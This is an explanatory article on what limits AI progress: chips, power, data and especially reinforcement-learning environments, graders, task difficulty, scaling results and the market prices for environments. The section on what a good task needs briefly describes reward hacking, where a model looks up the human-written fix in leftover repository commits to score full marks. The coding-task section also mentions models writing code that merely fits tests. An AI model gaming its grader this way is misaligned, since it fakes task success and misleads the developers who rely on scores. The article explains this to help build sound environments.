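# Reinforcement-learning environments, training-data quality and electricity supply as limits on AI progress

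## How a frontier model is made, and what a bottleneck is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Making one takes computer chips, electricity, text, human labels, practice tasks and researchers' time. The pace of AI progress depends partly on how fast the supply of these inputs can grow. Chips get most of the public attention, but developers also need electricity at the right site by the right date, and training data with correct answers. Since late 2024 they have also competed for reinforcement-learning environments, which are software in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. Whether a shortage of any of these inputs slows progress depends on how a model is made and how far one input can replace another.

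### The stages of training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes data collection as the first step in making a model. People do much of the work of gathering text, images and other material, removing duplicates and harmful passages, and putting the rest into a form that a model can learn from.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. An algorithm reduces the model's errors by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. Pretraining lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Pretraining requires enormous quantities of chips, electricity and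 text, though developers can reuse the text, unlike the electricity.

Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, each a request with a good response. This takes far less computation, but it requires labels, which are the answers, ratings or reference solutions that mark a response as correct. People with the right knowledge have to write or check them. The safety report describes post-training (everything after pretraining) as moderately heavy in computation and very heavy in labour. Synthetic data, which software generates, has begun to reduce that labour.

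In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at tasks instead of copying answers. A grader scores each complete attempt, called a rollout, and the training software changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A task is an instruction plus its grader. Each task belongs to an environment, which determines what actions the model can take and which files, programs or websites respond. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository with a bug. The environment supplies the operating system and tools, the instruction asks for a repair, and the grader runs the repository's tests. RL therefore adds environments, tasks and graders to the inputs for training. It also takes a lot of chips and electricity, because the model has to generate every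 rollout before a grader can score it.

Developers go through this sequence more than once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model: fine-tuning on a small set of worked solutions, then RL, then fine-tuning on the best outputs of the RL-trained model, then RL again. The second set of fine-tuning examples came from computation rather than human writers, a small case of one input replacing another.

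To deploy a model, the developer connects it to a chat interface, filters and other software, then opens it to customers. Every answer uses chips and electricity, and reasoning models use more of both because they write out long intermediate steps. Serving customers can therefore compete with research for the same machines. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computation for research and training, $2.7 billion on computation for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. After release, developers keep updating the model, usually by further fine-tuning, because that avoids another pretraining run.

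### A measured case

Outsiders can check little of this for the leading systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The most detailed measurements come from Olmo 3, a family of much smaller models that the Allen Institute for AI released with full documentation. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), says that the larger reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. One post-training step needed about 18 hours of running time to try its range of settings, but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

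Most of the work of making a model happens outside the final training run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip time for the whole Olmo 3 project. The final runs of all the models took 1.49 million GPU-hours, while experiments, failed runs and trials of settings took another 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. Counting only final runs makes RL look minor. In those runs, all the training after the fine-tuning that the variants share, including RL, took about 118,000 GPU-hours. With its trials included, RL alone took about 1.4 million. The whole project, including the generation of synthetic data, used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what a large nuclear reactor with an output of one gigawatt (GW) generates in half a day.

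Company accounts show a similar pattern at larger scale. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure money rather than operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Still, a shortage of chips probably limits how many ideas a company can try, as well as how large its biggest model can be.

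### What makes an input a bottleneck

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input whose shortage limits the pace of progress, so more of it would speed progress while more of the others would add little. Spending on an input is therefore a poor guide to whether it is the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026. Anthropic had discussed spending somewhat over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, according to a press report that Barber and Denain cite. Yet Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck, because extra computation on poor tasks is largely wasted. Some of their interviewees sell environments and have an interest in that conclusion, but a cheaper input can still limit what a more expensive one achieves.

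Two inputs are complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other. In the extreme case, neither is any use alone. They are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. Suppose a developer always needs 10 new tasks and 100 chip-hours for each unit of improvement, and has 1,000 tasks and 15,000 chip-hours. The tasks run out first, after 100 units. If the developer doubles its chip-hours to 30,000, it still gets 100 units, and the extra chip-hours go unused. If it doubles its tasks instead, it gets 150 units before the chip-hours run out. The bottleneck has then moved from tasks to chips. In general, relieving a bottleneck helps only until the next scarcest input becomes the limit.

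Real inputs seldom combine in such rigid proportions. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula from economics for the cases in between:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital (chips, in this setting), L is labour, α is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes. When ρ is below zero, they are complements, and output has a ceiling as long as one input stays fixed. With α = ½ and ρ = −1, for example, output can never exceed 2K, however much labour the developer adds. A developer with one unit of each input produces one unit of output, and adding labour alone could at most double that. When ρ is above zero, output has no ceiling, and a shortage of chips only makes progress more expensive.

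Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted this kind of formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computation and researchers' work came out as substitutes in the baseline version of the model, but as complements in the version that accounts for the growing scale of state-of-the-art models. The difference matters because, if an experiment is informative only near the scale of the best current models, clever researchers cannot do much to make up for missing chips.

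A bottleneck is easier to observe inside a single training run. RL on Olmo 3 used one group of chips to generate rollouts and another to update the model. Morrison and colleagues found that, even after considerable engineering work on the problem, the updating chips sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts. Adding chips to generate rollouts would have shortened the run, but adding more to update the model would not. Rollout generation was therefore a bottleneck in the strict sense, though a mild one, because a developer can move chips from one group to the other.

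### Expensive inputs and late inputs

An expensive input is a different problem from one that a developer cannot get in time at any price. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, made public on 26 October 2026, shows $8.9 billion of computing and infrastructure expenses and $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that the bills may become much larger. Such costs cut into profits and may frighten investors, but they slow model development only if the company runs out of money or the chips fail to arrive.

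Lead time is the time between ordering an input, such as a turbine or a grid connection, and being able to use it. It matters as much as price because demand grows during the wait. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the power demand of frontier AI will grow about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that orders a grid connection with a three-year lead time has to plan for about nine times its present demand. If it orders too much, it pays for unused capacity, and if it orders too little, it cannot pay to enlarge the connection in the third year. Long lead times and growing demand also push companies into very long commitments. Reuters, as cited by IBTimes UK, reported that in an earlier version of Anthropic's prospectus, about 80% of at least $518 billion in planned spending was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use.

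A company can get computing capacity sooner by renting existing data centres than by building new ones. Anthropic made several agreements with SpaceX's AI business between May and October 2026 and expects to have all the capacity by December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about seven months after the earliest agreement. But SpaceX is renting out part of its own data centres, so some of those chips have moved from one company to another without adding to the industry's supply. One company can escape a shortage by outbidding another, but the industry as a whole cannot, and forecasts of AI progress usually concern the industry.

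Inputs that people make by hand also have lead times. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was not so hard, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work was difficult. A start-up cannot solve those problems in a week by spending more.

### How practice tasks joined the list

Analyses up to 2024, including Epoch AI's estimates of the largest possible training run, covered mainly chips, power and the amount of text available. That was reasonable while most gains came from larger pretraining runs, which use little else. OpenAI then trained its o1 model by RL on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Other developers followed, and the tasks expanded to include office software and longer pieces of work.

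The older list did not disappear at once. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, covers computation, investment, data, hardware and energy, and judges computation to be more of a limit than data. Its reasons are that public text and other kinds of data would suffice for at least a few more years of growth, and that developers can increasingly use computation to generate data for reasoning training. A model can produce any number of solutions, but they are useful for training only if something can tell the good ones from the bad. This is easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer but much harder for a business report or a large change to a program, where the supply of graders and well-made tasks starts to matter in its own right.

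### Three tests for a claimed shortage

Sellers of an input benefit from talk that it is scarce, as do people who need an excuse for a late project. Three questions help distinguish a bottleneck from an ordinary cost.

One sign of a bottleneck is a price far above the cost of production. When suppliers cannot expand, buyers bid against one another and push the price up. If the price stays close to cost, supply is probably keeping up, however large the total bill. But a dominant seller can charge a high price without any physical shortage, and where a regulator sets the price, as with much of the electricity grid, scarcity tends to show up as a queue.

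One sign of a bottleneck is that projects are delayed for lack of the input. In September 2026 Oracle, which is developing a data-centre campus in New Mexico to provide computing power for OpenAI, invoked force majeure, the contract clause that excuses a party when events outside its control prevent performance. Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that this followed opposition from environmental groups and regulatory setbacks, which had complicated Oracle's efforts to secure power. This is better evidence than a complaint in an interview, because the claim has legal consequences. But it concerns a single campus, and a company that makes such a claim benefits if the other side accepts it. A count of delays across many projects would be stronger evidence, especially if someone other than the late party established the cause of each delay.

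A shortage does limited harm if developers can switch to a substitute at tolerable cost. Whether a substitute works can depend on the stage of training, even for what looks like the same input. Developers already use computation to generate examples for post-training, but Stanford HAI finds that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining. A substitute also has its own price and lead time. For example, an on-site gas turbine can replace a grid connection only if the developer can get the turbine sooner.

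## How a reinforcement-learning environment teaches a model

### One coding task from start to finish

Software projects keep their history as a series of commits, saved snapshots of all their files. To turn a past bug into an RL task, a builder takes the commit from just before the repair and writes an instruction describing the fault, such as an invoicing program rejecting 29 February as a date. The builder also needs tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves correctly. Barber and Denain explain that in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding tasks, some tests fail before the repair and must pass afterwards. Other tests already pass and must keep passing, so a repair that breaks another part of the program fails.

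The snapshot goes into a container, an isolated package of files and software that behaves like a small separate computer. During a rollout, the model writes text, and the surrounding software carries out any commands in it. The model might search for the function that checks dates, read it, change a line and run the program. The software adds the output of each command to the text the model reads before its next step. When the model submits its work or reaches a length limit, the grader runs the tests. Builders usually hide the tests from the model so that it cannot write code that merely fits them. The score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Each rollout starts from a fresh copy of the container.

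The training software then uses the scores to update the model's weights. A single score covers the whole attempt, so a pointless detour in a successful rollout gets as much credit as the line that fixed the bug. Over many rollouts, the model becomes more likely to take useful steps because they appear more often in successes than in failures. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) typically used 768 rollouts for each update, 16 for each of 48 tasks. The updated model then attempts the next batch.

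Tasks on a cloned website follow the same cycle. The environment might be a copy of a holiday-rental site with invented listings and prices. The model receives a structured description of the page and replies with clicks and typed text, and the grader checks the final answer, such as the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on given dates. In a spreadsheet task, the model might have to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. One cloned application can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds only one task because preparing another repository snapshot is fairly cheap.

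### Learning from a group of attempts

A score of 1 teaches a model more on a task it nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves, so training compares each score with an expected score. Older RL methods train a second model to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which instead has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average score. This saves the memory that the second model would take up but requires more attempts per task, because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an attempt's value for training depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

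For each rollout, GRPO computes an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The training software multiplies the adjustment for every piece of text in a rollout by that rollout's advantage, and limits how much one update can change any probability.

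Suppose the model attempts the invoicing bug eight times and succeeds twice. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.6. The update therefore makes the two successful repairs more likely and the six failures somewhat less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update, even though the developer has paid for eight rollouts.

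A task with a true pass rate of 0% or 100% always gives this result, and a task close to either end often does. The variance of a pass/fail score with pass rate p is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to zero at both ends. A group is useful only if it contains at least one success and one failure. For n independent rollouts, the probability of this is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Pass rate | Variance of the score | Chance that a group of 16 is useful | Chance that a group of 64 is useful |
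|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1.6% | 6% |
| 2% | 0.020 | 28% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.250 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.210 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 15% | 47% |

At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the probability falls to about 6%, and the group would need nearly 1,300 rollouts to bring it back to 73%. Dividing by the standard deviation helps a little, because it gives a rare success a very large advantage (about +7.9 for one success in 64), but it cannot help a group with no successes.

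These numbers fit what practitioners told Barber and Denain. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A pass rate of zero may also mean the task is impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. Such a task still produces a useful group almost every time, but the model has only 30 percentage points left to gain on it, and the same rollouts could go to a task with more room for improvement.

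When tasks are hard, a developer can use more computation in place of better-chosen tasks, but only up to a point. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find how many rollouts per task give the best result for a given compute budget. The best number rose with the budget and then levelled off, and groups of up to 2,048 rollouts did no better than groups of 512. On hard problems, which the starting model solved at most once in 16 attempts, large groups were essential for finding the rare successes, yet the best group size levelled off sooner. One would expect this levelling-off with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems.

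### Why tasks wear out

As the model improves, tasks that once gave mixed groups start to give groups with only successes. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, observed this in an environment that generates lists of numbers for a model to sort. When they limited it to short lists, the model mastered them and the share of useful groups fell to zero. When they used a very wide range of lengths, the model kept learning, but slowly, because most lists were too hard. They got better results by lengthening the lists whenever the model's accuracy reached 90%.

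Most tasks don't have adjustable difficulty. Once a model has learned to fix a particular bug in a repository, the developer can only retire the task. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem with a pass rate of 90% or more, and this improved the final result. Even a large collection of problems can stop producing much improvement. One small public model had trained on about 136,000 problems for over 20,000 GPU-hours, until it stopped improving. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems added 0.49 percentage points to its average on six reasoning benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues instead trained it for about 1,100 GPU-hours in 400 new environments with adjustable difficulty, and the average rose by 3.37 points. The two runs differed in several ways (the tasks, their variety and their difficulty), but the comparison shows that the model had not reached its limit.

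Developers can reuse a task many times, as long as the model still sometimes fails it. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites experiments on mathematical problems in which going over the same data up to 25 times worked almost as well as using fresh problems throughout. But a stock of tasks loses value with each stronger model, so developers have to replace the easiest tasks with harder ones.

### What a good task needs

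A good task first needs a sound grader, so that a high score means the model has done the work. In a coding task, a careless builder may leave later commits in the repository, where the model can look up the programmers' own repair. The model then scores 1, and the training update makes it more likely to look up answers in future, which is worse than learning nothing. Closing such gaps takes many rounds of checking. Sound tests can still be incomplete, because many repairs may pass them even though some are much better designed than others.

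Graders are easiest to build when checking an answer is simpler than finding it. Zeng and colleagues give the example of Sudoku. A program can make a puzzle by blanking out squares in a finished grid and check any proposed solution against the rules, without solving the puzzle itself.

The difficulty of the tasks should rise gradually across the collection. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a mixture of tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. The model learns from those at 5% and 30%, and as it improves, it starts to solve some of those at 0% occasionally. This works only if the tasks share skills, which is why another interviewee wanted tasks that resemble one another. Practice at finding the right file in a small repository may help a model do the same in a large one, but it probably won't help it complete an expense report.

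### Returns to more computation

Until 2025, nobody had published a reliable way to predict what a longer RL run would achieve. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematical problems. They found that the pass rate on problems held back from training follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

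Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the computation spent on RL, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model reaches half of the possible gain, and B describes how steeply the curve rises. B is about 2 for ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, so the model reaches about 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. In the paper's longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000.

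Some changes to the method affected the ceiling as well as the speed. Doing one part of the calculation with more precise numbers raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL computation. The curve shows that adding computation alone brings diminishing returns on a fixed collection of problems, which for mathematics numbered about 53,000. The experiments did not test how the number of problems affects the ceiling.

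A later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested such predictions by fitting curves to two RL runs and then continuing both to nearly twice the computation. The predictions were reliable on mathematics, the main training subject, but much less so on coding and planning. The run on mathematics alone kept improving roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computation, while the run that also included coding problems flattened out. A developer that extrapolates from a benchmark close to its training tasks may therefore overestimate how much a model will improve on other tasks.

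Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied two video games rather than language models in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They could use small runs to predict performance at up to 100 times the computation once they rated agents by how often each beat the others on the same levels, rather than by average game score. But they doubt that every environment has such a scaling law. In one game, the best model size did not rise steadily with computation, which they link to a known problem in which learning one part of a task holds back learning another.

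How much RL achieves also depends on the pretraining that came before it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles, where software can check every move. Models with better pretraining reached higher scores after the same amount of RL, and those pretrained on more games also improved faster. For one model size, the best share of computation to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same benefit from longer pretraining when the team trained it on mathematics. Pretraining and RL look like complements, in the sense used in the previous section.

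### Returns to more and different tasks

Zeng and colleagues trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on 50 others that none of the models had practised on. Each larger collection gave better results. Since a single environment of this kind can generate unlimited problems, the gain came from variety rather than the number of problems. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly found that training on 20,000 artificial problems spread over four kinds of coding exercise carried over better to mathematics than training on 25,000 real problems from programming contests.

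Among studies of models that use software tools, *Agent-World* (2026) covers the widest range in the number of training environments. As that number rose from none to 1,978, the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The score jumped between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then grew more slowly. *EnvFactory* (2026) also describes diminishing returns, because going from 50 environments to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85, but this is weak evidence, since the first step added more than twice as many environments. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that gains grow with the logarithm of the number of environments but soon level off if the new ones resemble the old.

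Adding more types of environment can also make a model perform worse. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) tested this by increasing the number of types, drawn from a pool of 200 environments that involve images as well as text, while keeping total computation fixed. Performance did not rise steadily and sometimes fell. A model trained on a mixture of these environments scored 10.7% lower on average than models each trained on only one, while the loss for text-based environments was 1.3%. When computation is fixed, each added type leaves less practice for the rest, so a developer that buys more environments may have to buy more computation to benefit from them.

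All these experiments use models far smaller than frontier models, and benchmarks that may resemble the training tasks. They support the claim that a narrow collection of environments limits what RL can achieve, but provide little evidence about how many environments a frontier developer needs, or whether the levelling-off after a few hundred would also occur with realistic office work.

### New abilities or old ones

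If RL can teach a model to do things it couldn't do before, better environments could keep extending its abilities. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, the pretrained model sets the limit, and extra environments help only until the model reaches it. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for a large k roughly indicates how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

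In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how models performed on mathematics, code and problems with images before and after RL. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematical benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

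A model given many attempts can guess the right answer, so the team read the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school-level mathematics questions. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They also found that the original models already gave reasonable probability to the reasoning the RL-trained models produced. RL had apparently made the model favor some of its solutions at the expense of others. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

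Much of the evidence that RL can extend a model's abilities comes from longer training or from tasks in which the model has to act. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours on a small model, as finding solution strategies beyond the original model's range. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with a search tool on questions that need two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model first has to find the director's name. Out of 100 such questions, the RL-trained model solved five that the original had failed in all 64 attempts, and could no longer solve one that the original could. RL thus raised the number of solvable questions from 77 to 81, whereas fine-tuning on worked examples of the same training questions reduced it to 73.

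The numbers are small, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Questions that need two independent searches gave another five gains and one loss, and a split at least as uneven as the combined ten to two would occur only about 4% of the time. The team's analysis also found that RL had shifted the model towards strategies it already used. Failing 64 attempts also doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a model with a pass rate of 1% fails 64 times in a row about half the time.

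Experiments with full control over pretraining suggest when each result appears. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL tasks were difficult for the model but not out of reach. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, RL on easy puzzles strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent but also strengthened some wrong ones. In the larger models, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts hardly changed.

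By October 2026 the two sides disagreed less. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues gave models 1,024 attempts per problem. RL usually raised the share of problems solved in one attempt and lowered the share solved within 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

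They also sorted the solutions by strategy. After RL, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model may already have had those strategies, since one it uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts about 72% of the time. In their mathematical model, shifting probability among existing strategies can widen or narrow coverage without creating new ones. So a rise in coverage at 1,024 attempts does not settle whether RL has created an ability.

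To a user, a very rare ability is hardly different from a missing one. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a user needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of a correct answer, and then has to recognise it. RL that raises the pass rate to 70% has given that user something new. The difference matters much more to a developer, because GRPO cannot strengthen a success that never occurs in a group of attempts. When none occurs, the developer has to find easier tasks that lead up to the hard one, start from a stronger pretrained model, or supply worked solutions. The value of another thousand environments therefore depends on how many of their tasks the model can already solve at least occasionally.

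## What environments cost and why good ones are scarce

Developers could begin pretraining with text already on the internet, but RL has no comparable stock of tasks. People have to construct most RL tasks from scratch, which takes a lot of labour, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). A market has grown up around this work, but few of its contracts are public. Most of what outsiders know about prices comes from interviews, leaked company figures and sellers' own claims.

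### Who builds them

Kourabi and Patel, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments in January 2026. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some hire programmers overseas to copy websites such as the food-delivery service DoorDash, while others specialize in software engineering or a single profession. Halluminate, which simulates financial work, had nine employees when it raised $30 million in October 2026. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says that annualized revenue is in the mid-eight figures (roughly $50 million) and that four of the top five closed-source US developers are paying customers (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

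The larger suppliers mostly began by selling labels or recruiting the people who write them. Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake have large pools of contractors, including doctors, lawyers and programmers, and now use them to write tasks as well. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies mainly offer people, because they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire. Mercor is also expanding through acquisition, and agreed in July 2026 to buy Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces and had raised $43 million four months earlier. Scale AI, once one of the biggest labelling companies, lost much of its work for other developers after Meta absorbed most of the company, because those developers did not want Meta to see which data they were buying.

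Developers also build environments themselves. This avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret, and for AI research tasks their own staff are the experts. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees had recently seen substantially more in-house development. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI is building an in-house team for human data to depend less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake.

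Software companies are natural partners for AI labs because they know the quirks of their products. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think these partners probably help create environments or tasks, but they do not know the terms. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it does not need to copy them. It has also tightened its limits on automated data collection from products such as Gmail, which makes them harder for others to copy.

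Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen start-ups and is often a new company's first customer. They suspect it wants many competing sellers, which would lower prices and attract investors who cover part of the cost. Managing so many suppliers takes more work, and they believe Anthropic now makes most of them build to a common technical format. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall.

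### Prices

The most detailed public source on prices is an interview study by Barber and Denain, which Epoch AI published by early February 2026. They held calls with nine people and received written answers from nine more. Four others checked the findings but did not contribute any. The respondents are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how much of the market the sample covers, but several independently gave similar figures.

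| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000, for very complex software tasks |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supply contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The price estimates for website copies are less well supported than those for tasks. The $20,000 figure comes from Kourabi and Patel, and the $300,000 figure comes from a single interviewee. A developer buys a copy once and can reuse it for later models. A $300,000 copy of Slack with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each task, while a $20,000 website with the same number adds about $67. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a web browser. At $20,000 each,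 300 copies would cost $6 million, which is very little compared with OpenAI's other expenses.

Sellers charge a premium for exclusive rights to a task because they can't then sell it to other developers, and there are only about five large American buyers. Exclusivity also means developers pay separately for similar work, so the industry gets fewer distinct tasks for its money.

The price of a task does not buy many hours of an expert's time. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and *Feeding the machine*, a feature article about the labelling business, puts pay at Surge at around $30 an hour. If both figures applied, a $2,000 task would pay for about 44 hours of writing and checking, and a $200 task for a little over four. Lawyers and doctors cost more, so the same price would buy fewer hours of their time.

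Reports from the second half of 2026 describe companies paying large sums for material to build tasks from. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan by the data company micro1 to spend $1 billion in 12 months on businesses' internal records, such as project histories, operating procedures and accounts of how teams made decisions. It offers more than $100,000 for a qualifying partnership, more than $500,000 for large datasets or continuing work, and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. Even if every partnership received only the lowest rate, the money would cover fewer than 10,000 companies. The plan depends on future demand, because micro1 is borrowing the $1 billion, which is about twice its annualised revenue that summer.

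### Total spending

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion a year on environments, which does not establish that it spent that much. Barber and Denain compare this figure with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, roughly double its 2025 figure. The ratio is one to 19, but the two companies differ in size. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic itself spent $4.1 billion on research and training computation in 2025. Spending $1 billion on environments would be about a quarter of that, or an eighth if that computing spending doubled in 2026.

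Newer figures for computation are higher. Claw Times, reporting third-hand on documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained, puts OpenAI's expected spending on research computing at roughly $30 billion in 2026. OODA Loop gives $121 billion for 2028. The $19 billion in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) covers all of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025, including staff, not just computing.

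Suppliers' revenue is a better guide to what developers have paid. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, cites figures that The Information took from a financial document. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, with about 91% of it (roughly $560 million) coming from foundation-model developers. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, puts Handshake above $1 billion a year and micro1 at $500 million, up from $100 million eight months earlier. Together the three companies were taking in about $3.5 billion a year before paying their contractors. Much of that money buys labels, ratings and evaluations, so the total overstates their sales of environments. It also leaves out Surge, the start-ups and everything developers build themselves.

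Inc. Russia also reports that some researchers think spending on data could one day match spending on computation. On these figures it is still far lower, since OpenAI's research computing alone costs several times the three companies' combined revenue.

Investors have nevertheless put a lot of money into the sellers. Mercor was valued at $20 billion in November 2026 (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026). Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July, and its backers include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026). Halluminate's investors also include researchers at those three companies. These insiders and researchers are well placed to know what their employers need, but as shareholders they also gain if their employers buy.

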